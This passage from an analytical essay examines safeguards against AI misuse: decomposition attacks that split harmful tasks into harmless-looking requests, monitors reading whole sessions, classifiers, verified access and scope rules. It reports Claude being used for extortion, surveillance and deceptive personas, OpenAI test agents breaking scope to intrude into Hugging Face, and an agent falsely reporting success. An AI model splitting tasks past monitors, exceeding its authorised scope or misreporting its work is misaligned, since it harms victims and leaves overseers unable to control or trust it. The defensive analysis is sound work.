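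Both requests in a pair would involve the same invented crime. In one scenario, the user says they have stolen files from ten fictional companies and intend to extort one. In the judgment version, the user asks which company to threaten, and in the technical version, they name the company and ask for a program that organises its stolen files. The two requests would match in length, tone, victims and what the user admits. People who didn't know the purpose of the study would then rate how much each answer could add to the harm, and the researchers would discard pairs with very different ratings. Without that step, a higher refusal rate for judgments might only mean that the test writer had paired serious judgments with trivial programs.

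The researchers would also need a second version of each pair that leaves out the criminal plan, because openness about the plan is the main rival explanation for what happened in GTG-34007. Suppose a model refused requests at the following invented rates.

| | Judgment requests refused | Technical requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| User states the plan | 95% | 93% |
| User doesn't state the plan | 30% | 28% |
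| All requests, if users state the plan in 80% of judgment requests and 20% of technical requests | 82% | 41% |

The model treats requests for judgments and for code almost identically, with a difference of two points in every row except the last. In the last row it appears twice as strict about judgments, but only because more of the judgment requests reveal the plan. An investigator reading the logs of a real operation sees something like the last row.

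Some of the requests without a stated plan could equally come from an investor, so refusing them isn't clearly the right response. The versions without a plan therefore measure how many innocent people the model would turn away as much as how many criminals it would stop. The requests with a stated plan are a clearer test, because almost nobody who announces an extortion has a legitimate claim to help with it.

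For each answer, the researchers would record whether the model refused, gave a partial answer, warned the user and then complied, or complied in full. They would also check whether the answer was of good quality. They could repeat the test with agents, giving each one a goal and recording whether it chose a victim itself, asked the user to choose, or stopped. For the technical request, the user would specify the victim from the start.

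The number of requests depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose a model really refuses 80% of judgment requests and 70% of technical ones. With the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce a false finding of a difference one time in 20. With 80% power, the study would detect the real difference four times in five. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

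*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The study would therefore need about 290 requests of each kind. Using every scenario in all four versions would require 1,160 requests per model in chat and another 1,160 for agents. To tell 75% from 70%, the researchers would need about 1,250 requests of each kind, so a small test that found no difference would be weak evidence that there is none.

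The formula treats the two sets of requests as unrelated. Matching the requests in pairs can reduce the number needed, because only pairs in which the model refuses one version and answers the other help show a difference. Suppose the model refuses only the judgment in 15% of pairs, only the technical request in 5%, and both or neither in the remaining 80%. The refusal rates could still be 80% and 70%, but about 155 pairs would be enough.

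Those pairs would have to come from different scenarios. Sending one request 100 times measures how consistently the model answers that request, and 100 versions of the same hospital extortion would mostly measure how it responds to requests involving hospitals.

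## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

The fifth premise is that refusing the judgments in a harmful task would still work if the task were reworded or split into smaller requests. Researchers have studied splitting mainly for technical work, where it defeats most safeguards that check one request at a time.

In January 2025, an attacker set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. The attacker had earlier asked ChatGPT questions that a hunter or a tourist could also ask, such as how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*).

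A better classifier wouldn't solve this if it still assessed each question alone, because the question doesn't contain the fact that makes it dangerous. The developer can block the question and turn away hunters and tourists, or answer it and perhaps give an attacker one part of a plan. A decomposition attack exploits this by splitting a task into several such questions and combining the answers elsewhere.

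### What attackers gain by splitting a task

Brown and colleagues consider an attacker with two models. One is strong but refuses harmful requests. The other is weak, refuses nothing and runs on the attacker's own computer, where it splits up the task and combines the strong model's answers. They measure what the strong model adds:

uplift = share of tasks completed with the strong model's help − share the weak model completes alone

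The tasks have to be too hard for the weak model alone, or the success rate shows little about how much the strong model helped. If the weak model completes 85% of the tasks in an easy test alone and 90% with help, the attack has a high success rate, but the strong model has added only five percentage points. Brown and colleagues found that an older test, HarmBench, was too easy in this way. With a simple trick to get past refusals, most models scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks.

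They therefore built a harder test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. GPT-4.1 rewrote existing questions about biology and cybersecurity to make them more dangerous, producing 4,800 candidates. The researchers kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, including 50 biology questions.

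When asked those 50 questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all and got 1.3% right. Splitting the questions raised its score to 45.3%, or 50.6% with an improved method, while the best attack that didn't split them reached 18.7%. Splitting raised scores much less for models that rarely refused. For example, o3-mini scored 77.7% when asked directly and 82.0% when the questions were split. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were lucky guesses.

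In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested agents that could act inside a simulated company's systems. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and personal targeting. Splitting the tasks produced 1,522 parts, about six per task. The agents received one part at a time and had no memory of the others, but the changes they made to files and databases remained in place.

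Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks. When given the tasks in parts, they refused at least one part in 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. The share they fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Claude Opus 5 refused the most whole tasks but completed 42.7% of the split ones. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes, such as malformed commands. A weak model with its refusals removed attempted every whole task and completed none, so the tasks required a capable agent.

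Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three safety classifiers on the parts, and the classifiers labelled about 97% of them harmless. If the other 3% were scattered at random, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one flagged part (1 − 0.97⁶). Blocking one necessary part can stop a whole task, so even a weak check helps somewhat until the attacker rewords that part and tries again.

The GTG-30006 case suggests that splitting also works outside the laboratory. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent with smaller pieces. According to Anthropic, the Iranian user presented much of the work as ordinary web development and spread tasks over later, smaller sessions. The user had free accounts in 16 separate organisations and ended up with fake login pages and a program that recorded what victims typed.

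Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the separate requests, so it is unclear how much splitting the task helped. The case also concerns code rather than the choice of targets, which the user had already made.

### Reading requests together

A monitor can detect a split task if it reads the parts together. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested a monitor that reassesses the whole conversation each time a new request arrives. The researchers assembled 4,634 tasks, including questions, image requests and work for agents, each with a version split into harmless-looking requests. On average, the split tasks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-4o.

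A small model with a carefully written prompt stopped 93% of the attacks. It outperformed larger or more specialised monitors while cutting costs by 90% and delays by 50%, and it still worked when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks. They called this kind of defence "surprisingly easy". But the 93% figure doesn't include false alarms, which matter as much because a monitor could stop every attack by blocking everyone.

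The monitor also works only if all the parts are in one conversation. Brown and colleagues tested a defence against users who spread a task over many conversations on one account. The defence keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests and judges them together, so a long run of innocent requests can't displace the suspicious ones. Their best detector scored 0.71 when it read single requests and 0.86 when it read the account's history, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of what the simulated attacker sent.

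### When nothing links the requests

An attacker with several accounts can defeat both defences if the company can't link the accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved how much protection is possible in that situation.

Suppose three accounts each request one part of a harmful task. They might belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. If the company sees exactly the same thing in both cases, any policy will treat them the same way, so it must either block some of the strangers' requests or sometimes give the attacker all three parts.

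For an attacker who tries once for each part, the lowest success rate that any defender can achieve is:

attack success = 1 − *B* ÷ *D*

*B* is the average number of innocent requests the defender is willing to block. Each harmful task has a part that the fewest innocent users request, and *D* is the sum of the numbers of innocent requests for those parts. If *B* is larger than *D*, attack success is zero.

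Suppose a harmful task needs three parts, which 10, 40 and 200 innocent users also request, respectively. The defender should concentrate on the first part, so *D* is 10. Always blocking that part stops the attack but turns away 10 innocent users. If the defender will turn away only one innocent user on average, it can block the part one time in ten, and 90% of attacks succeed.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

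- The defender sees every request and knows which ones the company can link, but has no other information about who will combine the answers.
- Nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from innocent requests for the same part.
- The attacker can complete the task only by collecting all the listed parts.
- Each request counts towards only one part of one task.

A second proof lets attackers and innocent users retry blocked requests, and assumes that their retries look alike too. It also assumes a steady flow of innocent requests. The lowest possible success rate becomes:

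attack success = 1 − *β* ÷ (*d* × [*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*])

Here *β* is the share of innocent requests the defender blocks, *R* is the number of attempts allowed, and *d* is the share of innocent users' tasks that involve the parts those users need least often. With *d* at 5.06%, a value from Sun and colleagues' data, and *β* at 1%, at least 80% of attacks succeed with one attempt, 90% with two and nearly 99% with 16. Retries also help innocent users, so if the defender counts only those who never get an answer, the number of attempts doesn't change the trade-off.

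Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused when asked directly. They also collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated everyday requests. One policy was to do nothing, and another used perfect information about what each request would supply. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the limits. The table shows four of them, along with an impossible defender that knows who will combine the answers.

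| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Innocent lookalikes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical policy within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Match each request to a list of known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Know exactly what each request supplies | 0% | 22.3% |
| Know who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

The best practical policy was an adaptation of the sequential monitor from the ICLR study. On 11 families of tasks that it hadn't been tuned for, it stopped 97.5% of attacks, but only by blocking 64.7% of the lookalikes. The original monitor achieved its 93% defence rate when it could see the whole conversation, so the two results don't conflict.

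The result depends heavily on how innocent users behave. If they keep returning through recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new ones, an ideal defender can stop every attack limited to one attempt by blocking about 0.8% of the lookalikes. If everyone arrives through a new account, it has to block 17.5%. But when the attacker can retry, at least 37% of attacks succeed after two attempts and 92% after 16. Sun and colleagues constructed the innocent traffic themselves, so the figures don't show how often real companies face either situation. Anthropic linked the 16 organisations in GTG-30006 only after the user had built the tools.

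### A deception that no conversation contained

The operators of the dating-app network GTG-15001 didn't need to split a task, because they left out the fact that users believed they were talking to people, which is what made the conversations harmful. The studio advertised its more than 20 apps as fully human and instructed the AI personas never to reveal that they were automated. The same replies could be harmless on a companion app whose users know they are talking to an AI.

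Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Someone who read them all together would have seen the scale of the operation and the repeated instructions, but not what the advertising had promised or that users paid for messages with coins they bought in the app.

The studio spread the work among AI companies too. It used one company's model to produce profile pictures and another's to suggest replies for the real people it had hired, who made video calls to convince users that the app was authentic. Even linking all of the studio's Claude accounts would therefore have revealed only part of the operation.

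In this case, Claude was making judgments about how to keep people talking. Each persona followed a fixed sequence of stages set by the instructions, but Claude chose the words for each person. It made these small decisions about persuasion without anyone asking it how to manipulate a victim.

### Why judgments might be harder to split

Code is easy to split because a function that copies files works the same way whatever the rest of the program does. Sun and colleagues' proof relies on this, since it assumes that the answer to an innocent user's request supplies the same part that an attacker needs. But making a judgment requires weighing facts against a purpose. A criminal who asks separately about ten companies' income, insurance and past breaches gets the facts but still has to judge how much each one matters, so in that sense the refusal has worked.

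Splitting seems to make answers worse even for factual questions. When Brown and colleagues used questions that the strong model was willing to answer, asking in separate parts gave worse results than asking directly. In one DecompBench task, an agent misread a reply, passed the wrong value to every later step, and then reported success. An agent that doesn't know the goal is unlikely to notice such a mistake. The problem should be worse for judgments, because every part of a judgment depends on the goal.

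The added cost of splitting requests could also matter in mass attacks. In the earlier invented example, an attack on 10,000 victims cost $30,000 to develop. Each tailored demand brought in $5 and cost $1 to produce, so the criminal gained $10,000. If splitting each judgment into several requests doubled the cost of each demand to $2, the gain would disappear. The extra cost would hardly matter in an attack on ten large companies.

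On the other hand, the final weighing may be easy. The attacker Brown and colleagues describe already has a weak model that refuses nothing, and that model could combine facts from the strong one. If finding the facts is the hard part, refusing to weigh them achieves little. The criminal may not need to split the judgment if an honest person would ask the same question.

Whether such an honest question exists also determines whether Sun and colleagues' proof applies. A classifier can block a judgment from the request alone if no innocent user would ask for it, but if many would, the classifier can't tell them from a criminal who conceals the purpose, however carefully it reads the request. The premise about evasion therefore depends partly on the one about innocent uses.

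### Target selection, valuation and pressure tactics

Selecting people by a sensitive trait is difficult to disguise. In GTG-54009, a commercial surveillance company appears to have used Claude to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. The system also sorted members of the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government. Neutral wording could hide why someone wanted those categories, but without the categories the product would have been much less useful to a government looking for its critics.

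The same case also shows how targets can still be selected after a task is split into smaller requests. Classifying a batch of 25 posts did not require a decision to go after anyone, and a pollster might ask for similar classifications. A customer could choose targets later by filtering the results. Anthropic banned the account during a pilot and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of the surveillance product against real targets.

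Companies are easier to rank under a neutral description, because investors and insurers routinely rank them. An insurer might ask which of ten clients would lose the most from a data breach, and an extortionist could use the answer. Hiding the purpose would make the ranking somewhat less accurate for the extortionist, since a company with a lot to lose may still refuse to pay, but none of these studies measured how much less.

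Valuation seems to be the easiest judgment to present as neutral analysis. A precise ransom estimate requires details about the victim's finances, its insurance and the stolen data, but the victim's own negotiator has the same details and wants the same estimate. A criminal can therefore include all the context and claim to be the negotiator. The model probably can't tell their requests apart unless the developer can verify who is asking.

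Requests for pressure tactics can only sometimes be made to look harmless. Choosing the most effective threat requires knowing what the victim fears and what the user wants from them, so a request with enough detail to be useful will often reveal the coercion. Even if the request looks harmless, the threat is recognisable in the answer. The user could ask for general advice on persuasion instead, but it wouldn't identify which secret a particular person most wants to keep.

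However, a model may help even when the purpose is fairly plain. In GTG-14020, the Chinese operation that monitored religious groups, Claude filled in templates for recording each target's scandals and exploitable leverage, and Anthropic mentions no refusals. Pressure also doesn't require a threat. The dating personas relied on attention and affection, which an ordinary companion app also provides, so Claude could apply the pressure without being told its purpose.

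### What researchers would need to measure

None of the four studies was designed to compare judgments with technical work. The closest result comes from DecompBench, whose category of personal targeting and harassment includes exposing employees' private information, identifying whistleblowers and collecting material for blackmail. Splitting the tasks reduced refusals in all eight categories, including this one, for all seven agents. But this is weak evidence about judgments, because in many of the personal targeting tasks the user has already chosen the victim and wants the agent to find or collect something.

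Two claims still need testing: that judgments lose more of their value than code does when someone hides the purpose, and that models refuse the disguised versions more often. Researchers could extend the test suggested earlier, in which novices estimate what past ransomware victims paid, by having the novices ask the hosted model in different ways. Whenever the hosted model refused, the novice would fall back on the open-weight model's estimate. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

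| How the novice gets the estimate | Close to the real payment | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model alone | 30% | None |
| Hosted model, extortion admitted | 31% | 1 point |
| Hosted model, neutral wording | 50% | 20 points |
| Hosted model answers parts, open-weight model combines them | 36% | 6 points |

In this example, the refusal holds up fairly well when the question is split but fails when it is reworded. A test that only split the question would make the safeguard look much stronger than it is. The researchers would have to repeat the test for target selection and pressure tactics, because neutral wording might leave a company ranking mostly useful but make a threat aimed at one person nearly useless.

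Supporters of the trade-off reading would also need the same measurements for code, in order to learn whether refusals of judgments hold up better than the technical refusals they would replace.

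## Safeguards aimed at delegated judgments

A criminal can reword a request or spread it over several accounts, so a developer that wanted to withhold harmful judgments would probably need more than one safeguard. The model could decline, or a classifier could block its answer. If the model is an agent, other software could check its plan or restrict the targets it may act on. A monitor could follow a whole session or account, and the developer could reserve some kinds of help for people it has vetted. AI companies already use most of these methods for technical work.

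### What the current classifiers cover

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic surrounded the model with classifiers that sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, removing stolen data from a network, encrypting files for extortion | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, moving between machines | Block |
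| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, identifying systems or people from public sources | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

Almost every example on Anthropic's list is a technique, and the list has no entry for choosing a company to extort or setting a ransom. Identifying people counts as low-risk, and the cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and social engineering without malware. Anthropic didn't design these classifiers to stop Claude from ranking victims for an extortionist, though Claude may refuse by itself, and Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the subjects these leave out.

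The rules for Fable 5.2 also mainly cover technical work. Pogorelec reports that its classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. An older model, Opus 4.8, responds to the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 responds to those about biology. Switching models limits technical help, because a weaker model will probably write worse exploits. It would do less to limit judgments if Opus 4.8 can rank ten companies about as well as Fable 5.2. Approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer cybersecurity restrictions.

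Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, and it credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to do harmful work. The criminals in those cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models instead.

### Refusals that depend on the user

A model can apply a rule about judgments more flexibly than a classifier, because it can decline one part of a task or give a partial answer. The model's main weakness is that it often has no information about the user beyond the current conversation.

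OpenAI has partly addressed this in GPT-6 Astra by training the model to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and to refuse them a broader range of dual-use requests. With the same method, a model could give most people a ransom estimate but withhold it from someone whose earlier conversations were about files they had stolen. This would avoid many of the mistaken refusals that result from screening everyone when few users are criminals.

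A criminal can escape a bad record by opening a new account. This is harder for honest professionals, some of whom, such as incident responders, would acquire bad records through their work.

### A classifier for rankings and prices

A developer could train a classifier to recognise answers such as a ranked list of victims, a price for stolen data or a threat designed for one person. Investors also rank companies, so the classifier would have to assess the answer together with the conversation and block it only if the context revealed a harmful operation. Its training examples should therefore include the same ranking in two conversations, one with an insurer and one with someone who has admitted to extortion.

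Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wide margin around requests for exploits mostly affects people who work in security, but one around requests to rank potential victims would affect anyone who compares companies or people for a living.

The classifier would also miss judgments that never appear as an answer. An agent that decides which folder is worth stealing may copy it without stating its choice. The developer has to examine the agent's actions to catch that.

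Developers also need to hear about failures. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, and has drafted a scale for rating their severity. The ratings cover how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure is classed as informational. One that only produced victim rankings might score zero, because the scale measures expertise in cybersecurity and ranking companies takes almost none. The draft lets reviewers raise a score that understates the real risk, but researchers may not look for jailbreaks that they expect to score zero.

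### Checking an agent's plan

A second model could read an agent's plan before the agent runs its first command, and list the choices the user has left open. Suppose a user tells an agent to find companies with exposed servers, copy whatever is valuable and draft a demand for payment. The agent would have to choose the victims, the data and the sum. The second model could stop the task before the agent made any of those choices.

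Asking the user to make the missing choices would work for honest tasks, since a tester can name the client's network. In an extortion task, it would only change a request for judgment into a request for technical work. The checker therefore has to distinguish incomplete instructions from criminal ones, and refuse a criminal task even after the user has named a victim.

Plans also change during a task. GTG-1002's agents decided where to go next as they learned about each network, so nobody could have reviewed those decisions in advance. A useful check would run again whenever the agent changed its targets or found new data, which would make long tasks slower and more expensive. A criminal could also split the operation among separate agents so that each agent's plan looked innocent.

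Anthropic is working on a way to detect such decisions while an agent runs. According to Guru and colleagues, it is developing signals for behaviour that MITRE's catalogue doesn't cover, including attacks that connect the model to hacking tools and "AI-directed pivot decisions". In a pivot, an attacker uses one compromised system to reach another. The signal would therefore concern who chose the next system. Anthropic's request-level blocks on activities such as ransomware development don't record this.

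Many pivots stay within one victim organisation. Moving between two computers in the same hospital is usually technical work, but an agent that moves from a software provider to one of its customers has chosen another organisation to harm. One affiliate of ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. A signal that counted organisations as well as machines would distinguish this case from an ordinary test of one company's network.

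### Acting only on authorised targets

A scope rule would let an agent act only on systems that the user has listed and is authorised to test. The developer wouldn't have to recognise a harmful choice of target, because the agent couldn't choose a target outside the list. Software could enforce the rule by blocking any command whose destination isn't on the list.

OpenAI trained a model to follow such limits after its own agents broke them. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in the company's test environments broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set.

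OpenAI tested this by giving the model a difficult assignment in an environment with deliberately vulnerable services. Attacking any of them counted as a violation. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. When OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. Without those instructions, we would expect about seven violations in 10,000 such runs, so software that blocks unlisted destinations would still be useful.

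The test measured whether the model obeys its user's limits, but not whether the user had the right to set them. A criminal could list a hospital as a permitted target. The developer would need evidence that the hospital had agreed, such as a code that the hospital publishes on its website at the developer's request. An attacker who already controlled the website could publish the code too, so the developer might also need to contact the hospital separately.

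A scope rule would stop criminals from delegating the choice of target to the agent, even if it didn't require proof of consent. It would have little effect on hackers who already choose their own targets, but it could restrict how they reach those targets. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels in order to reach guests connected with Ukraine. If the developer had required consent from the owner of every system, the group would have needed the Wi-Fi companies' consent as well.

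A scope rule covers only some judgments. An agent with permission to test one hospital could still decide which patient's records would be most embarrassing. The rule also doesn't cover harmful operations that involve no break-in, such as the Iranian unit's search of public tweets for government critics.

A developer can restrict access further by giving people a finished product without control of the model that makes it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product scans a customer's own code and returns vulnerabilities, severity ratings and suggested patches. A similar tool could tell a hospital whether it must notify patients after a breach, without ranking the patients by how much exposing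 their secrets would hurt them. This design works only when the product is safer than the model, so it wouldn't make a ranked list of blackmail victims safe.

### Monitoring sessions and accounts

A monitor can connect a judgment to the operation it serves. It could record which victims the user named, which the model suggested, what data the agent took and whether anyone later asked for a ransom estimate. It could then distinguish an estimate that follows a discussion of the user's own insurance from one that follows the theft of another company's files. Monitors have detected most split tasks in experiments where they could read all the parts together.

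These safeguards have to work quickly. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they used one stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A person who reviews the alert the next morning would be too late to stop breaches this fast, though they may protect the next victim.

Account histories are also unreliable when someone else is using the account. ShinyHunters affiliates stole an AI key from one of their targets and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A sudden change in activity might reveal such a theft. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton critically compares Anthropic's verification programme with the practice of banks, which look for similar changes in their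 customers' behaviour. This approach works poorly for penetration testers if the monitor compares them with ordinary users, because attacking systems is their normal work.

A developer can respond in stages to what a monitor finds. Under its usage policy, Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. Under the same policy, a blocked request doesn't by itself show that the user broke the rules. A developer that counted blocked requests as offences would punish some users for its classifiers' mistakes.

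### Verified access for professionals

Because the classifiers block so much legitimate security work, companies have created programmes that loosen them for approved users. Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three levels.

At every access level, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and exploit development by organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

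The programme mainly verifies people and organisations. An in-house or government testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the published requirements don't require Anthropic to check every target. By default, the programme covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a company needs separate approval to serve clients. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so it can monitor for misuse.

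OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity guardrails that OpenAI normally runs around it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Red provides specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained partly to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests. By default, approved customers can connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. Applicants provide identification and describe their work, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

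Neither programme seems designed for the people who most often need judgments that look harmful. Defense Access doesn't list ransom negotiation, insurance pricing or journalism among the work it covers. Anthropic's programme also changes only its cybersecurity safeguards, so a separate classifier for extortion would still block approved members. A developer that restricted ransom estimates would need a new programme for negotiators and insurers, although a dishonest negotiator such as Angelo Martino could join it.

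Approval would also be too slow for a hospital with a ransom deadline the next day. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although red-team reviews are taking longer. The hospital or its negotiator would therefore have to enrol before an attack.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers could repurpose the model's abilities. This criterion would be especially useful for judgments, because a consultant who builds a profiling system may run an ordinary business and describe the work honestly, while the customer decides whom to detain.

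### Three judgments in one operation

Suppose an extortionist needs three judgments from a model: which company to threaten, how much to demand and which threat to make. Suppose also that the model refuses each request 70% of the time, and that one refusal doesn't affect the chance of another. The extortionist would get all three judgments in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of operations.

The safeguard becomes much weaker if the criminal can try again. With three tries at one judgment, the chance that the model refuses every time is 0.7³ = 34.3%, so the criminal gets an answer 65.7% of the time. The criminal then gets all three judgments in 0.657³, or about 28%, of operations. If the criminal chooses the company, the model has to supply only two judgments, and the criminal gets both in about 43% of operations.

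Keeping a record of refusals across attempts would help. Suppose the developer suspends an account at its second refusal, so the criminal must get all three answers with at most one refusal. That refusal could come before any of the three answers, so the criminal's chance of success is 0.3³ × (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 8.4%.

| Safeguard and attempts | Model supplies three judgments | Criminal picks the target, model supplies two |
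|---|---|---|
| One try at each judgment | 2.7% | 9% |
| Three tries at each judgment | 28% | 43% |
| Retries until suspension at the second refusal | 8.4% | 22% |
| One try, with a disguise that works for every judgment or none | 30% | 30% |

A criminal who keeps the answers already obtained and opens a second account after the suspension gets all three judgments about 26% of the time. The user in GTG-30006 had signed up 16 organisations, and with that many accounts a criminal would almost certainly succeed. The developer's memory is therefore not much use unless the developer links the accounts.

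Suspending accounts at the second refusal would also hurt honest users. If a model mistakenly refuses 5% of a negotiator's requests, the negotiator has a 26% chance of at least two refusals in 20 requests. A better safeguard would record what the user asked for and detect reworded requests for the same judgment. If the original refusal applied to every retry, the success rate would return to 2.7%.

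The calculation is optimistic because refusals probably aren't independent. A criminal who convinces the model that they are the victim's negotiator may get its help with the ransom, the threat and every other judgment. In the extreme case, the story works for all the judgments or none, so 30% of operations succeed on the first try.

The safeguard is also weaker in a less extreme case. Suppose half of the criminals admit what they are doing and the model refuses 95% of their requests, while the other half hide it and the model refuses 45%. The average refusal rate is still 70%, but with one try at each judgment, 8.3% of operations get through, about three times the original figure. With three tries at each, 38% get through. A developer that measured only that average would miss this difference.

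### Removing ability from the training data

The safeguards described so far leave the model able to do the harmful work. A developer could instead try to reduce that ability by omitting material on cyberattacks from the training data.

This approach is attractive for open-weight models, which run outside most of the developer's other safeguards. Someone who wants the missing skill has to train the model further or supply the knowledge in another way. But hacking also depends on general programming skill, which a developer would want to keep, so a model might retain much of its hacking ability even after attack material is removed.

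Judgment would probably be even harder to remove. A developer could exclude ransom negotiation transcripts, leaked conversations between criminals and extortion manuals from the training data, and the model might then have less information about what past victims paid. But it could still estimate what a law firm would pay by using general knowledge of accounting, insurance, law and what people fear. Removing all of that knowledge would make the model much less useful to everyone.

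A criminal could also supply the missing information in the conversation. A short table of past ransoms might be enough to improve a model's estimates, while short notes are less likely to make a model much better at programming. Victims' negotiators would also lose access to some of the knowledge the developer removed.

Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with material on extortion and one without, then comparing their ransom estimates with what victims paid. They should repeat the comparison after giving both models a page of past cases. If the difference in accuracy disappeared, removing the material would offer little protection against anyone who could find that page.

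### What each reading costs

Under the added-safeguard reading, legitimate users still face all the existing obstacles to technical work and also lose some rankings, ransom estimates and advice on persuasion. Most of these losses would fall on negotiators, insurers and investigators. Under the trade-off reading, they would lose the same help, but security professionals would get more help with code. That benefit could be large, since many defenders have faced high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios.

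An attacker would need to supply different things under each reading. Suppose the existing technical safeguards let 20% of operations through, and the trade-off removes those safeguards completely. Suppose too that technical refusals and refusals of judgments are independent, and the attacker gets three tries at each judgment.

| Attacker | Added-safeguard reading | Trade-off reading |
|---|---|---|
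| Makes all three judgments personally | 20% succeed | 100% succeed |
| Picks the target and asks for the other two | 9% succeed | 43% succeed |
| Asks the model for all three | 6% succeed | 28% succeed |

These invented rates exaggerate the difference, because a developer would probably relax only some technical rules. But the trade-off would most help attackers who make their own decisions, and most of the hackers in Anthropic's cases at least chose their own targets. Under the added-safeguard reading, these hackers would still have to get the code past the technical safeguards.

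Developers can also ease the burden on defenders without weakening safeguards, as Anthropic believes it did when it reduced Fable's cybersecurity blocks. Verified access gives more help to approved professionals without giving it to everyone else.

A narrower version of the trade-off could use scope checks. The developer would relax its technical rules only for an agent working on systems whose owner had agreed to the test. The looser rules would then depend on who chose the target and with whose permission. An honest tester could usually provide the owner's consent, while a criminal would have to forge it, which is much harder than naming a victim.
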